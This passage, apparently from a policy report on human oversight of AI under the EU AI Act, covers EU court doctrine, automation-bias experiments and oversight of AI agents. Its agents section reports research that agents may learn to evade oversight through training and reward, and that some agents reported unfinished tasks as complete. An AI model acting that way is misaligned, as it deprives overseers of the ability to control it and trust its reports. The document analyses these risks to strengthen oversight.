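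The German court that referred the case said the rule was meant to give employers flexibility in dismissing young workers, who supposedly cope more easily with losing a job. The Court of Justice replied that the rule applied to everyone who had joined before 25, whatever their age at dismissal. The German government cited a different aim, stronger protection for workers with longer service, but the rule delayed that protection even for people who had served for many years. After 20 years' service, someone who had started at 18 was entitled to five months' notice, compared with seven for someone who had started at 25.

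Kücükdeveci could not rely on the directive alone, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. The German court also could not interpret the national rule to comply with the directive, because the rule was too clear. The Court of Justice resolved this by relying on the general principle. It held that the directive "gives specific expression" to the principle, and that national courts must refuse to apply conflicting national law. It also cited Article 21 of the Charter, which prohibits age discrimination and has the same legal value as the EU treaties.

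If human control over AI were a general principle of EU law, a rejected job applicant might be able to rely on it before December 2027, when Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment tools. A court might also set aside a national law that allowed the use of software that no one could stop.

### Minority shareholders

*Audiolux* (C-101/08), decided in October 2009, arose from a 2001 deal in which the Belgian holding company Groupe Bruxelles Lambert exchanged its 30% stake in the Luxembourg broadcaster RTL for 25% of the German media group Bertelsmann. Audiolux and other minority shareholders in RTL wanted to exchange their shares on the same terms. No EU directive gave them that right at the time, so they relied on a general principle of equal treatment for shareholders. Luxembourg's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law contained such a principle.

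There were plenty of rules to cite. One directive required companies to treat shareholders in the same position equally when raising or reducing capital. Another, adopted in 2004, required anyone who gained control of a listed company to make an offer to all its shareholders. A 1977 Commission code of conduct favoured equal treatment when control of a company changed hands, but it was only a recommendation.

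The Court held that EU law contained no general principle obliging a dominant shareholder to buy out the minority on the same terms. It reasoned that legislation protecting minority shareholders in particular, well-defined situations does not prove a principle that applies beyond them. The general principle of equal treatment did not establish the duty either, because shareholders could be protected in several ways and the principle did not determine which to choose. That choice required legislators to weigh the interests involved and write precise rules. The Court also considered the proposed duty too detailed to be a general principle, since general principles have constitutional status.

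The 2004 directive lets each member state decide what percentage of the votes amounts to control, bases the price on what the buyer recently paid, and allows exceptions. A judge could not derive these details from the idea that shareholders deserve equal treatment.

### Criticism of *Mangold* and the limits that followed

*Mangold* was the more controversial judgment. According to de Mol (2010), its critics included academics, member states and several of the Court's own advocates general, who advise the judges. Schmidt discusses one point of controversy in *The Principle of Non-discrimination in Respect of Age*, which is that Germany still had time to implement the directive. The judgment made the deadline that governments had agreed to matter much less.

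Other critics doubted that the principle existed. In a 2008 article, *Stop the European Court of Justice*, the former German president Roman Herzog and the economist Lüder Gerken wrote that only two of the then 25 member states, Finland and Portugal, mentioned a ban on age discrimination in their constitutions. If they were right, the Court had found a "common" tradition on very little evidence. That would encourage anyone arguing for a principle of human control, since few constitutions mention that either. But the hostile reaction gave the Court a reason to ask for better evidence in later cases.

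Not all national courts readily accepted the judgment. Germany's Federal Labour Court applied *Mangold*, but the dispute then went to the German Constitutional Court, where it was still pending when the Court of Justice decided *Kücükdeveci* (Schiek 2010). The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in July 2010. In December 2016, however, Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply the principle prohibiting age discrimination against a private employer, although the Court of Justice had just confirmed that national courts had to do so.

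The Court of Justice kept the principle but limited its reach. In *Bartsch* (2008), a company pension scheme denied a widow a pension because she was more than 15 years younger than her husband. The Court held that the principle did not protect her because the case had no link with EU law. In *Kücükdeveci*, the Court distinguished *Bartsch* because Germany's deadline had expired by the time Swedex dismissed its employee, which brought the German notice rule within the scope of EU law.

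*Association de médiation sociale* (2014) matters more for human oversight. A French employer had relied on a national rule to leave workers on certain subsidised contracts out of its headcount, which kept it below the size at which staff could have representatives. The Charter guarantees workers information and consultation, but the Court held that this guarantee needs more specific rules in EU or national law before it is fully effective. A court therefore could not use the guarantee to set aside the French rule in a dispute between private parties. The Court contrasted it with the ban on age discrimination, which by itself gives people a right they can rely on.

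### Three questions from the case law

The difference between the age cases and *Audiolux* comes down to three questions:

| Question | Age discrimination | Minority shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the principle come from? | International instruments and constitutional traditions, later also the Charter | Company-law directives and a non-binding code |
| Do the specific rules cover only defined situations? | Yes, but the principle does not depend on them | Yes, and there is no other source for the duty |
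| Can a court apply the principle without writing new rules? | Yes, by ignoring the age limit in a national law | No, it would have to settle thresholds, prices and exceptions |

The Court did not present these questions as a formal test, and none of the three judgments concerns AI. Applying them to human oversight is therefore an argument by analogy.

### Does human oversight have a constitutional source?

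Supporters of a general principle can rely on human dignity, which Article 1 of the Charter protects. In *Kücükdeveci*, the Court described the ban on age discrimination as a specific application of the broader principle of equal treatment. Supporters can argue that human oversight is likewise a specific application of dignity, because nobody should be subject to a machine that no person can correct. They can also point to the French case on phone and internet records, where the Court required human review under the Charter although the directive at issue did not mention it. At least part of the idea therefore has a source above ordinary legislation.

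Opponents can argue that the AI Act's recitals give human oversight a weaker legal source than the principle against age discrimination had. The Court of Justice found the source of that principle partly through the recitals of Directive 2000/78, which cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, United Nations treaties and the European Convention on Human Rights. Recital 27 of the AI Act traces human oversight to an expert group's 2019 guidelines, whose principles it describes as non-binding. The Court's decisions on human review have a constitutional source, but it consists mainly of the rights to privacy and data protection, which a sales forecast does not affect.

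For AI in general, opponents of a human control principle have the better argument. Dignity is a plausible reason to let people challenge a machine's decisions about them, but software that orders milk unsupervised does not seem to harm anyone's dignity. For serious decisions about individuals, supporters have a stronger case, although they may not need a new principle if existing Charter rights already require human review.

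### Are the rules confined to defined situations?

Article 14 looks much like the company-law rules in *Audiolux*. It applies only to high-risk systems, the Act excludes purely military ones, and legislators left out the proposed Article 4a, which would have stated a principle for all AI systems within the Act's scope. Citing other laws alongside Article 14 does not by itself prove a general principle, because the minority shareholders in *Audiolux* also cited several laws and their argument failed.

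The laws on human involvement require different things. When the GDPR lets a company automate a decision under a contract, the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend a courier's account. Passenger screening staff must review every hit, while a recruiter who oversees a ranking tool can probably read only a selection of applications. Anyone who claims that all four rules express one principle has to say what that principle requires, and the rules may share only the requirement that a person be involved somewhere.

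Supporters of a general requirement can fairly reply that the AI Act's limited list of high-risk uses does not rule out a wider principle. Directive 2000/78 also covered only employment and occupation, and it let member states justify some differences of treatment based on age. The Court nevertheless treated it as the expression of a wider principle.

But this reply only removes an objection. In *Mangold*, the evidence for the principle came from outside the directive, so the directive's narrow scope did little to weaken it. If the main evidence for a principle of human control is Article 14 itself, that evidence covers only what the article covers.

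Even a recognised principle of human control would not cover all AI, because general principles apply only within the scope of EU law, as *Bartsch* and *Kücükdeveci* show. An army's targeting software would probably fall outside that scope as long as national security remains a matter for the member states.

### Would a court have to write the details?

In both age cases, the judge could apply the principle by ignoring one national provision and following the rest of German law. Without the age limit, Helm needed an objective reason for the fixed term. Once Kücükdeveci's early years counted, she was entitled to four months' notice. A court that wanted human control over the chain's forecasting software would have no such rule to apply. It would have to decide who oversees the software, what that person must understand, how quickly she must be able to intervene and how much the chain must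 spend on it.

Legislators have not settled all of this even for high-risk systems. Article 14 does not specify whether the recruiter must read 2,000 applications or 400, and the standards bodies are still working on the details. *Audiolux* and *Association de médiation sociale* suggest that the Court would leave such choices to legislators.

Supporters could respond with a much simpler principle: nobody may operate an AI system that no human can stop. A judge could apply that principle without choosing staffing levels. The Court also applies principles as open as proportionality without waiting for legislators to define them. In the passenger data case, it derived fairly detailed conditions for human review from the Charter and the directive together.

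The simple version is workable but would require little of most companies. The chain can stop its forecasting software by cancelling the subscription, so it would comply even if nobody ever looked at an order. The principle would impose a real constraint only on systems that people could not reliably switch off. If supporters add that people must understand the system, monitor it and intervene in time, the principle would require more of ordinary companies, but it would again involve the choices that *Audiolux* leaves to legislators.

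A general requirement of human control therefore probably fails the test, mainly because it lacks a constitutional source of its own and because any demanding version needs detailed rules. A narrower principle is more likely to pass, namely that a person must re-examine an error-prone automated result before an authority acts on it against someone. This principle has support in the Charter, and the Court has already applied it in more than one case.

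This conclusion could change. Mazur argues in *Equal Treatment of Shareholders Following the Audiolux Case* that even *Audiolux* did not end the debate about whether shareholder equality is a general principle of company law. A principle of human control would become more plausible if national constitutions began to protect it, because the Court could then cite a source outside the AI Act.

### Using Article 14 without a general principle

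Even if Article 14 fails the test, it can help judges interpret other laws. For example, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the decision to suspend a courier. A court might have to decide whether an employee who took ten seconds to confirm a suspension really made that decision. It could look at Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and ask whether the employee understood the software's limits and had the competence and authority to reject its recommendations.

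Courts should borrow from Article 14 with care because it is in some respects the weaker rule. It allows an overseer to check a selection of results, whereas the directive requires a human to decide every suspension. The directive's wording is clear on this point, so a court should not let a platform use Article 14 to justify spot checks. Clear wording also limits what a court can add. In *Kücükdeveci*, the Court of Justice said that national judges must interpret national law in line with a directive "as far as possible", but this did not allow them to contradict the plain text of the German rule. Without a general principle, a judge who finds no oversight duty in a law cannot create one by citing Article 14.

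Legislators can create a general requirement themselves, as they did for minority shareholders. The 2004 directive came too late to help Audiolux, but it gave shareholders in listed companies much of what the Court later declined to derive from a general principle. An EU law could likewise extend Article 14 to AI outside the high-risk list. Its drafters would have to decide which systems to cover, what the overseers must be able to do and who pays for the oversight.

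## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

If legislators extended Article 14 to all AI, many more people would have to oversee software. The supermarket chain's store managers, for example, would have to watch the forecasting tool as well as run their shops. This would make sense as a safety measure only if people notice when a system is wrong and can correct it without overriding it when it is right. Researchers have tested this with recruiters, bank staff, doctors and online workers, and most of the results are discouraging.

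### Recruiters and bankers with biased advice

The experiment closest to the chain's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between applicants, with or without advice from AI.

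The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well at the sums or repay generously. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it gave better grades to men and Germans.

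That summer, each professional made 12 choices between two applicants. Those in human resources hired people to do the sums, the bankers chose whom to lend to, and both earned more if they chose well. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair software's advice and 477 saw the generic software's advice. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate.

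The professionals knew which version they had, but they followed the generic software as often as the fair one. Even when the software graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic software's advice still made them less likely to choose Italians than professionals who decided alone.

The effect on gender is less clear. Professionals without AI favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), the team's conference paper, reports that professionals using the generic software discriminated against women instead. The longer report's detailed analysis shows this reversal only among male professionals. With the fair software, the gender bias disappeared.

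The professionals also did worse than the software, as the averages in the report show:

| | Sums solved by the person hired | Units repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with generic advice | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the generic software | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Chosen with fair advice | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair software | 61.2 | 114.9 |

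Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. They could have earned more by accepting every recommendation. However, the researchers did not test the software on a separate group of applicants, so its advantage may be exaggerated. Accepting all of the generic software's recommendations would also have meant accepting its discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair software partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

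The experiment gave the professionals little opportunity to show their skill. They saw six characteristics of each applicant and got no feedback on their choices, whereas the chain's recruiter can read a whole application and may find something the software missed. The professionals also made every decision themselves, and nobody could examine the overall results or halt the software, which are the powers that matter most if the recruiter reads only some applications.

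Other people follow biased advice much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

### Doctors and online workers with wrong advice

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, suggests that training is not enough to achieve this. In summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

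Doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without training and no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and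 45.5%. The simulated AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

The effect looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

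Experts who had the right answer gave in to wrong AI advice in about 7% of the 560 assessments. In many of the assessments this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among those where it could happen must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

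A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. But anyone could look up the correct emissions figures in a table, while the recruiter has no such reference, and her scepticism might more easily turn into the algorithm aversion that Gaudeul and colleagues observed.

These experiments mostly measure whether people accept wrong advice. People can also overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this has happened with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its design cannot detect this kind of error. Such errors matter if the recruiter relies on the tool to flag 200 uncertain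 applications, because she may assume the others are fine.

### How checking can add errors

An overseer can catch some errors and still make a system less accurate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 (5%) of them wrong, and a person checks them all. She corrects 30% of the errors, leaving 350, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, adding 190 new errors. The total rises from 500 to 540.

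She would do more harm if the system were more accurate. If only 1% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, she corrects 30 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturns 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 268.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the overseer corrects and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Checking reduces the number of errors only if:

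*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

At an error rate of 5%, *c* must therefore be more than 19 times as large as *w*, and at 1% it must be more than 99 times as large. In the example it is 15 times as large, so this overseer improves only systems that are wrong more than 6.25% of the time. A better overseer would change the result:

| Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors left out of 500 plus new ones | Errors left out of 100 plus new ones |
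|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 540 | 268 |
| 40% | 2% | 490 | 258 |
| 60% | 1% | 295 | 139 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 248 | 90 |

For the system with 500 errors, she reduces the total number of errors if she corrects more than 38% of them, or if she still corrects 30% but wrongly overturns fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions. For the system with 100 errors, catching more of them cannot reduce the total as long as she overturns 2% of the correct decisions, because she then adds 198 errors and can remove at most 100.

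Earlier research shows the same pattern. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), they found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell where the AI was better than the person and rose where it was not. *Humanwashing* concludes from this that better models may lead to poorer results when people work with them.

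The calculation changes if the overseer checks only the cases the system is likely to get wrong. Suppose the system with 500 errors flags 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 300 of the errors are among them. The same overseer now corrects 90 errors and wrongly overturns 14 of the 700 correct decisions, so the total number of errors falls from 500 to 424. She reviews a tenth as many decisions, but she never sees the 200 errors that the system failed to flag.

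Human review of air passengers benefits from this effect. Most of the software's hits were false alarms, so a reviewer had far more errors to correct than correct results to overturn. If 500 of 600 hits are wrong, even the overseer in the example clears 150 innocent passengers and wrongly clears only two of the 100 people who deserve a closer look.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. In the first example, the overseer removes 150 errors and adds 190, but she still reduces the total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, at least 1.3 times as harmful as the ones she adds. This could easily be true if the errors she removes are mostly unjust rejections and the ones she adds are mostly interviews for weak applicants.

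### Who must prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of this bias, although it arises when the deployer uses the system.

The software house can influence automation bias through the software's design, for example by showing the ranking only after the recruiter has read an application. But psychologists also trace the bias to people's motivation and to the organisation they work for. The software house cannot decide how much time the chain gives the recruiter, or whether her manager complains when she departs from the ranking.

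The chain can decide both, and Article 26 requires it to give the recruiter training, authority and support, but that article does not mention automation bias. The Act provides for awareness of the bias without settling who must prevent it. If the software house displays a clear warning and the recruiter reads it but approves everything anyway, each company can plausibly claim that it has done its part.

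Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a design that leads them to agree uncritically arguably fails this broader test, but someone would have to prove that it does. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an authority can identify automation bias only if it knows what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often difficult or impossible to establish. They propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, and they ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias itself instead of just requiring awareness of it.

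### Green's case against oversight rules

For his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that required human oversight. He found that they assumed, without evidence, that people could provide it. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

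Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics show that it is often wrong. The city replies that a social worker will make the final decision, which sounds reassuring, and buys the software. If the social worker usually follows the predictions, the errors continue and she gets the blame for them. Without the promise of oversight, the city might have had to fix the software or do without it.

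Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The AI Act addresses part of this criticism. Oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems, and providers cannot use it to excuse poor accuracy or bad data. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must also generally assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures. But they do not have to show that those measures work, and the public has no vote on whether they adopt the system.

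Green's proposal keeps people in control of AI by letting them decide whether an agency uses a system, instead of relying on one employee to catch its mistakes. This is close to what the Commission called human-in-command. His evidence therefore weakens the case for requiring a person to check every decision much more than the case for requiring that systems stay under human control.

### Conditions that help overseers

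Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and drivers who took over from an autonomous car in time. The article also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation of the ranking may therefore help the recruiter less than its inclusion in Article 14 suggests.

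The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent harm. In the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it describes several conditions that make oversight more useful:

- The overseer has enough time to react and an interface that lets her step in quickly.
- She has real authority. When the British exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, which gave about 40% of pupils lower grades than their teachers had predicted.
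- The system indicates how confident it is in each result and how it reached it.
- The system hands difficult cases to a person. A welfare system, for example, could alert an official when someone's income records contradict each other.
- Built-in limits stop the system from working outside the conditions it was designed for, so that safety does not depend on the overseer alone.

The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as fully automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It cites police in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool's prediction of whether a suspect would reoffend, although the decision was formally theirs.

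Showing the system's confidence is the best supported of these ideas. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in earlier tests and a green, yellow or red rating of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

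However, the researchers produced the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models. The doctors caught more of one model's errors because these ratings helped them see where to look. This works well as long as the models make different mistakes, but if they all miss the same error, the light is green and the doctor may trust the wrong answer more than she would have without the light.

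Gaudeul and colleagues want overseers to be able to justify their overrides, and want organisations to review those overrides for bias. But the results of Beck and colleagues suggest that the recruiter will depart from the ranking less often if she has to write a paragraph each time she does. The chain could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not she agreed with the software.

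*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from law, psychology and computer science, treats human intervention as both a safeguard and a source of risk. On this view, good oversight means correcting a system's errors without interfering when it is right.

### Testing an oversight arrangement

The chain could measure both parts of that ability by giving its recruiter old applications for which experienced staff have already agreed on the right result, with some errors mixed in. It would record how many errors she corrected and how many correct results she overturned, and enter both figures in the formula above. AESIA's "forced error" mode counts only the corrected errors, so an overseer who rejected every result would get a perfect score.

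A useful test must also measure how the software performs alone and, ideally, how the recruiter performs alone. Otherwise the chain could find that she corrects many errors but miss that the software makes fewer errors alone than with her. Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing designs, such as different ways of explaining the ranking, to find out which helps overseers most.

Such tests are difficult when errors are rare. In 300 ordinary cases with an error rate of 5%, the recruiter would encounter only about 15 errors. If she caught five of them, her true detection rate could be between roughly 12% and 62%. Planting more errors would give a more precise figure, but it might also make her more alert than usual. In the two trials with doctors, half of the suggestions in the flawed sets were wrong, so the results may not apply to systems that rarely fail.

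For discrimination, there may be no agreed right answer to compare her decisions with. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, which a system cannot satisfy all at once. The chain could still submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and check whether she treats them differently. That would reveal one kind of unfairness, but not whether the software gives too much weight to unbroken careers.

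Walter (2023) argued during the negotiations on the Act that organisations should rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The chain could meet this condition by testing oversight of a recruitment tool that it uses every year. Testing oversight of every spam filter and translation program would cost more than the errors it prevented, so a general duty of oversight would have to rest on guesses about whether oversight helps.

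Nearly all these tests concern single outputs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research has concentrated on artificial checking tasks and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. Little is known about how reliably a team notices that a whole system has gone wrong and stops it. A team with good statistics may be better at this than one person is at judging individual applications. Researchers could test this by introducing a gradual fault into a copy of the ranking tool, such as a growing penalty for career breaks, and counting how many recruitment rounds pass before anyone halts it.

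## AI agents and loss of control under the Act

A ranking tool produces one list per recruitment round, and a team can examine the list before anything happens to the applicants. An AI agent may act without such a pause. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses other software to carry them out and adjusts its plan as it goes, usually without a person's approval at each step. Article 14 applies to an agent if it is high-risk. The Act also places separate duties on companies that develop the most powerful models, on which many agents run, and these cover the risk that people lose control of a model altogether.

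### Why nobody can check every step

Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its ranking tool with a recruitment agent. The agent reads the 2,000 applications, asks applicants for missing documents, ranks them, books interviews and writes the rejection letters. If it takes 15 actions per applicant, it takes 30,000 in all. A recruiter who spent ten seconds approving each action would need 83 hours, not much less than the 100 hours she would need to read every application herself.

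*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in overseeing AI agents. Approving every action removes the autonomy that companies buy agents for. Reviewing only the overall results preserves that autonomy but can come too late to prevent harm that builds up over many small steps. For example, a recruitment agent might give interview slots to whoever replies first. No single booking would look wrong, but applicants who work during the day would miss out, and the recruiter might notice only once the slots were full.

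An agent may also evade human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces this risk to two parts of a language model's training. The training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision. Developers may then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and evading a check sometimes earns one. An instruction to respect oversight may not override what the model has learned.

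Nannini and colleagues conclude that the limits must be outside the model. An agent that summarises emails, for instance, should have read-only access to the inbox, so that it cannot delete messages, whatever the model produces. They also cite a study in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The recruiter therefore needs a way to check the agent's work that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

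### When an agent is high-risk

The Act does not define agents, but they fall within its definition of an AI system. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent's classification depends on what people use it for, not how it works. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one built in the same way to summarise meetings generally has to meet only transparency duties. The chain's recruitment agent would therefore need human oversight under Article 14, but an agent that ordered its milk would not, even if it could spend the chain's money overnight without supervision.

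This is difficult for a company that sells a general office agent, because it cannot know whether a customer will use the agent to reject job applicants. The company can exclude recruitment in its contracts and block it technically, or build the agent to the high-risk standard from the start. If the chain nevertheless turned a general office agent into a recruitment tool, Article 25 could make the chain the provider, which would make it responsible for the agent's design as well as its use.

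Other EU laws barely cover the agents that Article 14 leaves out. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software sold on its own, but it deals with security against attacks and manipulation. The General Product Safety Regulation probably does not apply to software that is not part of a physical product. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU pre-market rule requires these agents to be safe for people in normal operation. A general requirement of human control would also cover them.

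### Agents that change during use

The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change after its first assessment that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This works well for software that changes through updates, but an agent's behaviour can change without an update.

Nannini and colleagues consider some of these changes harmless. If the provider has tested and documented the ten tools an agent can use, the agent's choice among them is part of what the provider assessed. But further training on data from real use may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest problem is gradual drift. For example, the recruitment agent might find a new way of combining its tools, or its memory of earlier rounds might slowly change how it treats applicants.

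The paper's main conclusion is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If the provider cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in testing, it cannot show that the recruiter can understand and monitor the agent. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers regularly record the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original test results, and reassess it when the difference becomes too large.

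This conclusion does not make all high-risk agents unlawful. An agent with a fixed set of tools, complete logs and a memory that the chain erases after each round would have a much better chance of complying. Nannini and colleagues describe their conclusion as the current legal position, but the high-risk requirements will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027, so engineers have some time to make drift traceable. The legal argument is plausible, although the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, when the paper appeared.

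### Setting the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose to supplement live supervision with "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts work, the person responsible for it sets the rules and values it must follow and the situations in which it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, she reviews what it did and revises these limits for the next round.

The recruiter's limits might include these:

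- The agent may invite applicants to interviews, but only the recruiter can release rejection letters.
- It may not search for applicants on social media.
- It must pass on any application that mentions a disability or asks for special arrangements.
- It must pause and alert her if far fewer women than usual reach the interview list.

If she then finds that people with daytime jobs missed out on interviews, she can add a rule that slots stay open for three days.

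Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design because the limits concern a particular use of the system, and people can revise them after seeing how it behaves. They give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The driver cannot intervene in time, but she may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal is compatible with Article 14. Records that the recruiter can compare with her rules help her monitor the agent, as paragraph 4(a) requires. Rules that include their reasons help her interpret its output under 4(c). The power to revise the rules, together with automatic pauses and handovers, helps her override the agent under 4(d) and stop it under 4(e).

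The override is the most doubtful part of this argument. A rule the recruiter wrote in March does not by itself let her reverse a rejection in April. Baum and Laux accept that advance limits affect the process as a whole, and that changing an individual result requires someone who can step in before it takes effect. Advance limits alone would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14.

Baum and colleagues do not claim that they would be. In their proposal, the limits also determine when a person must intervene while the agent is working. This combination fits the corrective reading of Article 14, under which an overseer must be able to intervene but need not make every decision. It would probably satisfy the article if the recruiter could also intervene on her own initiative. That ability matters because the agent may never alert her to situations she did not foresee.

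Nannini and colleagues suggest that live intervention is most necessary when an action is irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment, and the provider's risk assessment finds that checking it afterwards leaves too much risk. A person must then be able to intervene before the agent acts. Meanwhile, the agent can continue any work that does not depend on that action. For example, it can keep booking unrelated interviews while the rejection letters wait for the recruiter.

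Inspection afterwards depends on what was recorded. Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log cannot show whether a human could have intervened. It might record that the agent sent 1,900 letters at two o'clock and had permission to send them. To show that the recruiter could have stopped the letters, it would also have to record that she had the authority to stop them at that moment and enough time to use it. Janssen has designed an experiment to test how much this extra information helps, but has not reported any results.

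### Who sets the limits, and whether they work

The employer would normally set the agent's limits as part of its duties under Article 26, but the provider would have to build an agent that can follow them. Baum and colleagues leave open whether setting its own limits could count as a substantial modification and make the employer a provider. If so, the employer would have a reason to accept the provider's default limits even when its own would protect applicants better.

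Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that anticipatory oversight might create only an illusion of control. Those in the chain could write impressive rules and hold monthly inspections without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this risk and claim only that their conditions make the illusion easier to recognise. One condition is that someone must compare the agent's actual sequence of actions with the rules, instead of merely recording that an inspection took place.

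They advise companies to postpone using high-risk agents if oversight of those agents must be anticipatory to be effective, because evidence from agents already in use suggests that current systems do not meet the conditions they set. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents whose drift nobody can trace. On both arguments, the word "effectively" in Article 14 can keep a system off the market if people cannot oversee it well enough. That would be a strong form of human control, but it would still apply only to high-risk uses.

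### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act regulates the model inside an agent separately. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

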